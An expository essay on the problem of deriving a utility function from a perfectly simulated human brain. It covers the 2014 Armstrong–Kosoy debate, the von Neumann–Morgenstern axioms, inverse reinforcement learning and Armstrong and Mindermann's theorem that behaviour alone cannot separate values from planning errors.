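# Extracting a utility function from a simulated human brain

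## What is given, what is wanted, and the 2014 objection

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. An agent that follows one takes whatever action has the highest expected number, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, need more from them, because an AI that does nothing except maximise a utility function is as good or as bad as that function. Writing a suitable one by hand looks hopeless, since people value a great many things and cannot list them. An old proposal is to scan a human brain completely and derive the function by working out from the scan what the brain's owner values.

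The proposal assumes a complete record of a person's brain and a simulator, a program that uses the record to predict correctly what the person would do given any sensory input. Neither exists for a human being, and complete wiring maps exist only for much smaller animals. Even with both, someone would still have to derive from them a utility function that an AI could safely maximise. This is the extraction problem, and better scanners would not solve it because it already assumes perfect data.

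### The exchange

On 17 March 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, titled "Friendly AI ideas needed: how would you ban porn?" ("Friendly AI" was a common name at the time for an AI that would be safe and good for people.) Armstrong wrote that building such an AI requires making vague human concepts perfectly clear. As practice on a smaller problem of the same type, he asked readers for a rule that would ban pornography but spare eroticism. The rule had to be clear enough that a scriptwriter would know what to cut, and he ruled out answers of the form "I know it when I see it".

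Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who then posted as Squark, objected that the builders did not need to sharpen human concepts. They could instead show the AI a human, or an uploaded human brain, and tell it to maximise that agent's utility function. The only concept that needed sharpening was that of an agent with a given utility function, and she believed she was close to formalising it. She had in mind a mathematical operator that takes in a digitised agent and returns a utility function. The agent could be supplied in white-box form, with its inner workings open to view, or in black-box form, for instance as chat logs. The operator would not be specific to humans, so it would also return the utility function of an animal, an alien or another AI.

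Another commenter could not see how such an operator would work. The commenter granted Kosoy a big, messy data file of neuron states and connections, and a simulator that accurately predicts what the brain would do, then asked, "How do you turn that into a utility function?" Kosoy pointed to her formal work, and the commenter called this a philosophical answer to an engineering problem. Building an AI on a particular person's utility function requires both a definition, which specifies the function, and a construction, a procedure that produces the function or a usable approximation of it. Kosoy had offered no evidence that a construction was possible. Her plan relied on a component that nobody knew how to build and that "seems possibly as hard as the original problem".

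### When choices fit a utility function

Kosoy's case rests partly on a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of fruit and a 30% chance of cake. $L \succsim M$ means that an agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$, and $L \sim M$ means that it likes them equally. The theorem assumes four axioms.

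- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$ (or both). The agent can always compare.
- Transitivity: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- Continuity: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, then for some probability $p$ the agent is indifferent between $M$ and a gamble on the other two, $M \sim pL + (1-p)N$. No outcome is so good or so bad that no odds can offset it.
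- Independence: for any $N$ and any $p$ above zero, $L \succsim M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$. Mixing the same extra possibility into both sides leaves the ranking alone.

If an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $L$ gives outcome $x_i$ the probability $p_i$ and $M$ gives it $q_i$. The function is unique up to its scale and its zero point: any other function that does the same work has the form $a\,u + b$ with $a$ positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. A utility of 7 means nothing by itself, and neither does one person's 7 next to another person's 3.

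If an agent obeyed the axioms, a simulator would be nearly enough to construct its utility function. We assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, we offer the simulated agent a choice between having it for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. We adjust $p$ until the agent is indifferent, and that $p$ is the outcome's utility. The simulator can reset the agent after every question, so it never gets tired or suspicious. The agent would still have to understand and believe the offers, which would be hard when the outcome is, say, the next thousand years of history.

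No utility function can represent choices that run in a circle. Suppose someone takes fruit over cake, cake over cheese, and cheese over fruit. A utility function for these choices would need $u(\text{fruit}) > u(\text{cake}) > u(\text{cheese}) > u(\text{fruit})$, which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Starting with fruit, such a person would also pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the fruit back and three pennies fewer. Armstrong said in the thread that he often has preferences like this.

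Armstrong described an easy fix to show how little it achieves. No two choices are exactly alike, so one can always add detail until each choice is unique, then invent a function that rewards whatever the person did. His example was a subject with a strong preference for putting the left foot forward on seeing a deodorant advertisement, on Tuesday mornings that are the birthdays of prominent Dutch politicians. Kosoy replied that her functions are defined over possible universes, not choices. This helps less than it seems to, because a universe includes the choices people make in it, so a function can still reward only the universe in which the left foot went forward. She acknowledged in the same reply that the operator might have to give extra weight to simple functions.

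### Fruit at noon, cake at midnight

People also break the pattern in more ordinary ways. For example, a person might choose fruit over cake at noon and vow to stay off cake, then find both in the kitchen at midnight and eat the cake. The simulator predicts all of this without error, including the vow.

When she made her vow at noon, she was already ranking her midnight options, and she put the fruit above the cake. At midnight she ranked the same two outcomes in the opposite order, so we can't explain the reversal by treating noon cake and midnight cake as different outcomes and saying that she likes fruit early and cake late. Her preferences at each moment may obey all four axioms, in which case the theorem gives two valid utility functions, one for each moment.

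If an AI stocks her kitchen in the evening, it should not buy cake according to the noon function, but it should according to the midnight function. Adding the two functions does not resolve the conflict, because the scale of each is arbitrary. If the noon function gives fruit 1 and cake 0, and the midnight function gives fruit 0 and cake 1, the sum is a tie. Multiplying the midnight function by ten does not change the choices it describes, but it makes cake win. Multiplying the noon function by ten instead makes fruit win. The axioms do not determine how much weight each function should get.

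The brain record would show which circuits were active at each hour, but it would not obviously show which of them represent the person's values and which represent appetites that got in the way. Armstrong later helped to prove that behaviour alone cannot show this either.

### What a usable answer needs

A function fit for an AI to maximise has to meet several demands that a record and a simulator leave open.

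1. It must rank outcomes in the world. The simulator works at the edge of the skull, with sensory input going in and speech and movement coming out. A function over her sensory input would score a convincing picture of fruit as highly as fruit. How much to count as part of the outcome is a further choice. Armstrong mentioned people who would pay, while on holiday, to learn early whether they got a job, although they can do nothing with the news, and he thought this incompatible with a standard utility function. Kosoy found it entirely compatible: uncertainty makes people nervous, and nervousness is unpleasant. But once calm is part of the outcome, an AI might find sedation the easiest way to provide it.

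2. It must separate values from mistakes. If she reached for the cake in the dark because she took it for the fruit, the AI should ignore the choice. If she knew what it was, the AI perhaps should not.

3. It needs a rule for inconsistency, for circular choices as well as for a broken vow.

4. It needs a date. People change, and somebody has to choose which moment of the person's life the function represents. Kosoy's answer was that a programmer should give the AI the function the programmer has at that moment. She thought human values change slowly enough for this to work. The cake suggests that some of them turn over in twelve hours.

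5. It must give sensible answers about situations the person has never met, since a powerful AI would create many of them. The simulator will return some behaviour for any input at all, but bewilderment and panic are behaviour too.

6. Someone must be able to tell whether it is right. Anyone can test a simulator by comparing its predictions with what the person does. There is no similar observation to hold a utility function against. If the function agrees with what she says she wants, it has added little, and if it disagrees, somebody has to decide which of the two to believe.

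Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?* disagreed about how to meet that last demand. One saw it as a quality control problem to be settled by software tests. Another wanted the builders to rely on strong theory to get the AI right, and to test only the theory's assumptions, where possible. Checking the function by reading it through is probably not an option. *Fake Utility Functions*, an essay for the blog Overcoming Bias, warns that a human morality can't be compressed into a simple utility function, just as a large computer file can't be compressed into 10 bits.

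### Does the AI need a construction?

Kosoy rejected the demand for a construction and said she did not know what "construction" meant in this context. She expected a general AI to take a mathematical definition of its utility function as input and work out the rest itself.

"The $10^{100}$th digit of pi" completely defines a number that nobody has computed. Someone betting on it could give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, then revise those probabilities if an argument ruled out the odd numbers. Kosoy's AI would treat its own goal the same way. The formula and the brain file together define its utility function. The AI assigns probabilities to the function's possible values, acts on the averages (which Kosoy called logical expectation values), and improves its estimates as it computes more, probably through some kind of random sampling.

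She did concede that if the AI design people eventually find accepts only certain kinds of utility function, someone must convert the defined function into an acceptable one, and that building the converter might be very difficult. The problem may be larger than that, because her formalism at the time expressed utility through a Solomonoff expectation, an average over all computable hypotheses that gives more weight to shorter programs. No program can calculate this average exactly, so the AI would have to approximate it, and an AI that maximises a poor approximation of a goal is in effect pursuing a different goal.

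Under Kosoy's reply, the builders no longer have to compute the utility function, but they do have to write a correct formula for it before they switch the AI on, because the AI will pursue a wrong formula just as faithfully as a right one. In 2014 she had a sketch of such a formula, which compares how well an agent serves a goal with how well random agents would serve it, and she said she did not have the final version. The commenter's objection still holds in a narrower form, which is that nobody had shown that the right formula exists or how anyone would recognise it.

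### Is there anything to find?

Armstrong had a more basic doubt. He thought humans do not follow anything like a utility function, so the AI would have to construct one. People change their preferences depending on how a choice is framed, give in to social pressure and flattery, and confuse what is true with what is pleasant to believe. He saw no sign that the brain contains "a hidden box with a pristine and pure utility function" that people then carry out badly.

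Kosoy answered with two chess examples. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, often played less than ideal moves, but it still seems fair to say that it was trying to win. She also imagined a chess program that sometimes uses quick rules of thumb, such as giving check whenever it can, and sometimes searches ten moves deep. Not all of its decisions are rational, but its utility function is still winning the game. On this view, an agent's bad choices show that it is imperfect but don't settle what it wants.

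The comparison works for chess because everybody knows the goal beforehand. Deep Blue's engineers built it to win, and the rules of chess define winning, so a weak move is a mistake by an undisputed standard. Nobody has such a standard for the midnight cake, so the mistake could be either eating it or making the vow.

Kosoy did find a weakness in Armstrong's position. Armstrong had suggested elsewhere that when a person's preferences conflict, the AI should work out how the person would resolve the conflict if asked. Kosoy wanted to know what that means if the person has no consistent preferences underneath. One possible answer is that people form the preference when they are asked, as they do when ordering from a menu. But then the result depends on how the question is worded and who asks it, and somebody has to choose those as well.

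The two also wanted different things from the function. Armstrong wanted one that would give humans a good and worthwhile existence if an AI maximised it, whether or not it matched anything in anyone's head. It might be the modest function of a "nanny AI", which would keep humanity from going extinct or building dangerous AIs and otherwise leave people alone. Kosoy asked why anybody with utility function $U$ would build an AI to maximise some other function $V$, when an AI that maximised $U$ would surely do better by $U$. That is a good argument for somebody who has a utility function, but the two disagreed about whether anybody does.

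### An earlier hope

By 2014, the plan of starting from a brain and letting the AI do the rest was ten years old. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, insofar as those improved wishes agree. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. To find a volition, the AI might take a complete readout of Fred's brain state, add the facts that Fred lacks, and do "something complicated". Yudkowsky called this last step "the dynamic" and did not claim to have one. He pointed out that the name guarantees nothing, since anyone could give it to a process that models Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves.

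He did describe how the result could go wrong. An extrapolation has spread when it is unpredictable, and muddle when the wishes contradict each other, as with someone who will not want a banana if he gets one and will complain if he doesn't. It has distance when the present person would struggle to recognise the result as his own. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

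The broken vow looks like muddle, and one of Yudkowsky's cases suggests how he might have resolved it. Fred decides to murder Steve and claims he is doing it to protect others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that if he had less hatred he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore left the murder out of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, the woman's vow should take priority over her desire for cake if, on reflection, she wishes to be someone who keeps such vows, though she may instead wish that she worried less about cake.

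### What "as hard" could mean

The 2014 commenter hedged the objection with "possibly" and did not explain it. The original problem in the thread was Armstrong's question of how to give an AI a goal that matches what people value. Extracting a utility function could be as hard as that problem in three senses, some of which would damage Kosoy's plan much more than others.

The plan may be circular, because extracting the utility function may require first settling what humans value. Someone else in the thread argued that many operators turn minds into utility functions, that they give different answers for the same mind, and that one can identify the right operator only by already having a human utility function. Kosoy asked in return whether anyone could interpret a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, as wanting something else. Armstrong thought that deducing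 a true maximiser's utility function was a very different problem from assigning one to an agent that doesn't have one. If the circularity objection is right, the plan fails as it stands. Establishing the objection would require showing that every way of deriving a utility function from a brain depends on a value judgement that no fact about the brain can settle.

Extraction may well be at least as hard as alignment, in the computer science sense that a solution to extraction would yield a solution to alignment. This is an odd objection, since any plan that works must contain such a solution somewhere. It also may not be true of alignment as a whole. Yudkowsky treated choosing something good for the AI to do as a separate problem from keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, and from designing a framework in which a stable goal does not wipe out the human species. He thought the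 framework was the hardest of these. Even a perfect utility function would leave the stability and framework problems unsolved.

The commenter may only have meant that extraction would take as much work as the problem it replaces. The remark that followed, that this "isn't a good way to do engineering", fits that meaning best. The plan would still have a point if it took equal work, because neuroscientists could do part of it and might learn things that other approaches to alignment could use. Partial success is harder to value, because a map of half a brain is still useful to somebody, but a utility function that is half right may be useless or even harmful if it is given to a maximiser.

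## Inferring values from perfectly predicted behaviour

A perfect simulator of a person would reveal the person's policy, which is what they would do in every situation. Since the late 1990s, machine learning researchers have tried to infer goals from policies, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with the actions and look for a reward function that would explain them. If this worked on people, the reward function could take the place of the utility function that Kosoy wanted to extract.

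In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed agent acts optimally, and they included the case where the observer knows its entire policy. Even then, many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour. For example, a function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell described the full set of functions that fit a policy and proposed choosing the one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), critics objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so nobody should expect the demonstrator to outperform every alternative.

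Most later work therefore assumes noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts optimally from then on. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the agent is. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always takes the best action. If fruit is worth 1, cake is worth 0 and $\beta$ is 2, the agent takes the fruit about 88% of the time. Small mistakes are common under this model and expensive ones are rare.

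If people behaved like this, a complete policy would nearly solve the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what would remain unknown, drawing partly on *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). An observer could not detect bonuses that cancel out, such as five points for entering the kitchen and minus five for leaving it. Within a given environment this hardly matters, because reward functions that differ only in such bonuses rank all policies in the same order.

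The woman who chooses fruit at noon and cake at midnight does not behave like this, because her reversals aren't random. Suppose an observer who ignores the clock watches her for ten noons and thirty midnights. She takes cake three times as often as fruit, so the formula gives cake a reward $\ln 3/\beta$ higher than fruit's. With thirty noons and ten midnights, fruit's reward would be higher by the same amount, so the result depends on when the observer watches. Rewards that vary with the hour would fit her choices perfectly, but they would bring back the two conflicting functions, one for noon and one for midnight.

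### Unlimited data

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined how to infer a human's goals given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the human would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He called this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he still considered it wide open.

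Christiano argued that an AI that only has to match a human expert can copy the expert, so a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But an AI that is supposed to make better decisions than the expert needs a model of the expert's errors to determine which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to discard. This is why he called the error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy doesn't help in choosing an error model, because a wrong account of someone's values combined with a suitably wrong account of their errors can predict their behaviour just as well as the truth.

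He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought that describing how humans fall short of rationality would be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he expected it to be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone building such an AI wants. Progress in cognitive science might also show that the question has no well-defined answer.

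### Planners and rewards

Christiano gave reasons to expect difficulty. Armstrong, who had doubted in 2014 that people have utility functions at all, later worked with the machine learning researcher Sören Mindermann to turn the difficulty into a theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which they published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, split a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ contains what the person wants. The planner $p$ contains everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, forgetfulness, habit and bias. Mathematically, the planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. If

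$$p(R) = \pi,$$

then the pair $(p, R)$ is a decomposition of the policy $\pi$, and it is compatible with a person who follows $\pi$.

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, as someone who owns a simulator would. Further watching can't teach the observer anything, so the only remaining task is to find the right decomposition of the policy.

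**Theorem 1.** For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

*Proof.* Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

The second half of the theorem, which is true by definition, is that if a planner can produce the policy, then some reward function makes it do so.

The proof is trivial, as its authors cheerfully admit, but it means that no behaviour rules out any reward function. The woman might want nothing except a green kitchen and be so bad at pursuing it that she eats fruit at noon and cake at midnight and never buys paint. To call this absurd is to assume something about how badly people plan. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing the policy if her reward function is $R$ is

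$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and nobody can calculate it without $P(p)$, a prior view of which planners people are likely to have. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and observing an optimal agent in enough different environments removes much of the remaining uncertainty. But Theorem 1 holds however much behaviour we observe, because $\pi$ already covers every situation.

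An AI that doesn't know the reward function might try to play safe. Its regret is the reward it loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a similar problem:

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\,R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy. Whatever the AI does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose the AI must serve either fruit or cake, once, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The worst it can do is serve a food worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. If it picks one food with certainty, it risks that regret. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward in the same case is 0 when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1, and no other policy can guarantee a lower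 regret. An AI with sensible probabilities over reward functions would do better on average, but Theorem 1 implies that it can't get those probabilities from behaviour alone.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem because infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements. They choose a simple one. The same preference for simplicity might rule out the green kitchen, because a planner that turns a love of green paint into ordinary eating habits sounds very complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit.

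They then built three decompositions that fit any policy and are plainly wrong about people.

- $(p_\pi, 0)$: the reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and carries out the policy. The woman wants nothing and acts by reflex. An AI that accepted this would have no reason to do anything for her.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: the reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The woman is perfectly rational, and she wanted to make the vow just as much as she wanted to break it. Armstrong's joke in 2014 about the left foot and the deodorant advertisement used a function of this kind.
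- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: every action she takes costs her a point, and she always picks the worst action available. An AI that believed this would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do.

Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy in one step, by applying the planner to the reward function. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, and no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three pairs above are also just the policy with a few lines of code around it. Writing $K$ for description length, we get

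$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

for every compatible pair $(p, R)$ and a small constant $c$, and the same holds for the other two. If the woman's policy took a billion bits to describe, each of these pairs might take a few hundred more, and no rival could be more than a few hundred bits below the billion. The true account of her values, whatever it is, can't win on simplicity by any useful margin.

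### Two stories about the cake

The same paper contains a result that is harder to laugh off. For any planner $p$, define its negative $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of every reward before planning, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. If we give this planner the flipped reward function, the two flips cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Every decomposition therefore has a counterpart with the opposite values and the same behaviour. The two have nearly equal description lengths, since adding two minus signs takes very little code.

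The woman's eating habits, for example, could mean that she wants fruit and fails to act on that at midnight, or that she wants cake and fails to act on that at noon.

| | Fruit | Cake | Planner at noon | Planner at midnight | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants fruit, fails at midnight | +1 | −1 | takes the higher reward | takes the lower reward | fruit at noon, cake at midnight |
| Wants cake, fails at noon | −1 | +1 | takes the lower reward | takes the higher reward | fruit at noon, cake at midnight |

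Nothing she does could favour one story over the other. Her vow fits both, because she makes it sensibly if she wants fruit, and as part of the noon failure, perhaps out of guilt about food, if she wants cake. An AI stocking the kitchen should buy fruit in the first case and cake in the second. If it gave the stories equal probability, it would expect zero reward from either food and have no reason to prefer one.

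If the planner and reward function were negated everywhere, the woman would also want pain and hate her friends, and few people would take that description seriously. But negating them only where food is concerned also reproduces her behaviour, and needs only a little extra code to mark off the food. Some people actually hold this view of her.

### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the simple decompositions and the mirror images. They also conjecture that any reasonable decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, and they support this with informal arguments.

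They argue that a reasonable planner has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A planner must specify the size of this effect for each person and each product, not just a general tendency, and account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

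This argument is incomplete, because the policy already contains all those effects. The paper adds that judgements about what counts as a bias vary in ways that the policy doesn't determine. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer was rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Picking one decomposition requires settling many such questions, and each answer adds information. The paper also notes that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one. It presents this as suggestive, but this is probably its weakest argument, since very few of those people were looking for an algorithm.

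If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours absurd accounts over reasonable ones. A reasonable account that needed 100 more bits than "she wants nothing" would have a prior probability about $10^{30}$ times lower. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable account is about as simple as the absurd ones, so a simplicity prior still wouldn't distinguish it from them. The mirror images don't depend on the conjecture.

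### How far the theorem reaches

Description length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct decomposition is the single character 0 and every other decomposition takes millions of characters, so that simplicity would pick the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if it can express a few basic operations briefly, such as flipping a sign or finding the largest number in a list. This definition is somewhat circular, since "reasonable" means whatever makes the proof work, but every common programming language meets it, and the designer of the special language would already have to know the correct decomposition.

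The idea also fails under other measures of simplicity. A measure that counts running time would penalise the greedy decomposition, which evaluates the policy once for every possible action, but a small change removes the delay if planners can read the reward function's code. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three simple pairs, but one can still divide the complexity in any proportion by treating the woman as acting purely on reflex in half of all situations and as perfectly rational in the other half.

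The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only the policy. Two brains could produce the same behaviour by different means, and a brain record would show the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that white-box access might reveal preferences that can't be inferred from behaviour, if someone knows what the internal parts mean. When behaviour is the only evidence, the theorem proves the 2014 objection that extraction is circular. The version of Kosoy's plan that works from chat logs therefore fails, unless her operator contains an assumption about values that can't be learned from the logs.

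### How people manage

People infer what others want every day, and they often agree about it. A man who pushes at a door marked "pull" obviously wants to get in. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann et al., 2020) starts from the observation that people can infer a goal even when the attempt fails, and presents a program that does something similar. The program models the agent as a planner that searches a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again, so a failed attempt can still be evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

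This is only an apparent counterexample to Theorem 1, which applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, and they cannot be learned by observing the agent. Tan and colleagues' program also relies on a normative assumption, that agents fail by searching too little, so it would never conclude that the man at the door is trying to stay outside and keeps failing.

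The theorem therefore leaves extraction possible as long as somebody adds the missing assumptions, and most adults seem to have a workable set. These could perhaps be learned from people, for example by asking thousands of observers which of the woman's choices was the mistake. But their answers are also behaviour, so treating them as sincere and competent is itself a normative assumption, although most people would grant it. The harder difficulty is that people agree most when the stakes are lowest. Nearly everyone agrees about the door, but people will disagree about the cake, and a powerful AI would face many more questions like the one about the cake.

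### Writing the assumptions down

Some researchers have tried to specify particular biases by hand. In two 2015 papers, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this with a method that infers an agent's biases and preferences at the same time. One of the biases was hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue rewards that are available soon. A simple form of it divides a reward's value by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience.

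This fits the cake example well. Suppose that cake gives her 5 units of pleasure as soon as she eats it, that fruit gives her 10 units of feeling well eight hours later, and that $k$ is 0.2 per hour. At midnight the cake is worth 5 to her and the fruit $10/2.6$, or about 3.8, so she eats the cake. At noon, midnight's cake is worth $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, and midnight's fruit $10/5$, or 2, so she vows to have the fruit. The same two rewards explain why she makes the vow and why she breaks it, and an AI that accepted this account would stock fruit.

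The model gets this result because its designers decided that the 10 and the 5 are her values and that the discounting is an error. The same numbers would fit a woman who really does care more about the present, and whose vow at noon interferes with what she wants at midnight. Calling the discounting an error is a normative assumption. It may be a good one, but someone would have to make a similar decision for every human bias, and psychologists have catalogued hundreds.

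In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, using a neural network that can imitate many kinds of planning. Theorem 1 means that a flexible enough network could match any reward function to any behaviour, so they had to constrain it. They either trained the network on tasks where they already knew the reward, or started it as a nearly rational planner and let it adjust. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so poorly that it lost more accuracy than it gained from learning. Even with a perfect network, both approaches would need assumptions. The first needs someone to know what people want in the training tasks, and the second assumes that people are close to rational, which is the assumption that excludes the mirror images.

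*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines what happens when an observer assumes the wrong link between rewards and behaviour. Some errors are harmless. If the observer gets $\beta$ wrong in the noisy model, all the inferred rewards are too large or too small by the same factor, so every ranking stays the same. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a very mild error in the assumed link can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. The paper measures that error by whether it would be safe to optimise the inferred function in place of the true one, which is the right test for a function that an AI is going to maximise. Mild errors don't always have such large effects, but the result suggests that a rough description of human bias might not be good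 enough.

### Recent results on what behaviour can reveal

Research from 2025 and 2026 describes more exactly what an observer can infer, and the positive results all assume something about the planner. For example, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) narrows down an agent's rewards by placing it in different environments, but assumes that the agent is noisily rational in each one.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops the assumption that the person already knows how to get what they want. It first considers a learner whose average loss, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can work out which option is best for this learner from its last choice. But no method can reliably recover how much the learner values each option, because a learner who settles on fruit behaves the same whether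 cake is slightly worse or disgusting. A utility function needs this information to compare gambles. The paper then considers a learner who gradually becomes noisily rational, and proves that an observer can recover the rewards from the frequencies of its past choices. For example, someone who still takes cake 12% of the time reveals roughly how much worse it is.

Behaviour also leaves beliefs uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's world model, its internal picture of how things cause one another. The paper is mainly about predicting what an agent will do in unfamiliar conditions, and a perfect simulator would already provide those predictions. But the agent's beliefs would still be uncertain, as with the cake that the woman took in the dark.

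Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether an observer can detect a biased user from choices alone. Their user plays a set of slot machines and gradually learns which one pays best. A biased user sees a win as a win with probability $u$, and mistakes a loss for a win with probability $v$. A machine that pays with probability $\mu$ then appears to pay with probability $u\mu + v(1-\mu)$. If $u$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 0.3, a machine that pays half the time seems to pay 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose machine actually pays 60% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long the game lasts. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can do no better than guess whether the user is biased.

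The paper also gives a way to expose confirmation bias, which makes a user discount bad news about a machine they already trust. If the observer secretly forces a long run of losses on that machine, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough bias keeps playing. With enough forced losses, the observer can make the chance of a wrong verdict as small as desired.

A simulator would make such tests easy, since its owner could force losses on the simulated person and then reset the simulation. But the complete policy already includes the person's reaction to every possible run of losses, and Theorem 1 applies to complete policies, so the extra behaviour alone can't determine the test's answer. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that the user is playing to win and updates correctly on what they perceive. It would count a person as biased if they kept playing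 a losing machine because they liked its music.

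## Labelling the parts of a mind and combining partial preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, but a brain record contains more than behaviour. If the record showed that the neurons active during the woman's noon vow held her values, and that those active at midnight produced a lapse, it would settle the argument about the cake. Armstrong has argued that the record alone can't show this because it has no labels. He has also proposed a way to add labels and build a utility function from the parts they identify.

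### Three levels of knowledge

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Armstrong distinguished three things that someone might know about an agent.

- Black-box knowledge covers only the agent's policy.
- White-box knowledge adds the algorithm: what the internal parts are and how they pass information to one another.
- Structured white-box knowledge (Armstrong's own term) adds what the parts mean, with labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

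A commenter compared the white box to a robot's source code with every name replaced by a random string. A programmer could still see that one module calls another, and could run the code a line at a time, but would find no variable called "preferences". A complete brain record would similarly show how the parts interact without labelling any of them as preferences.

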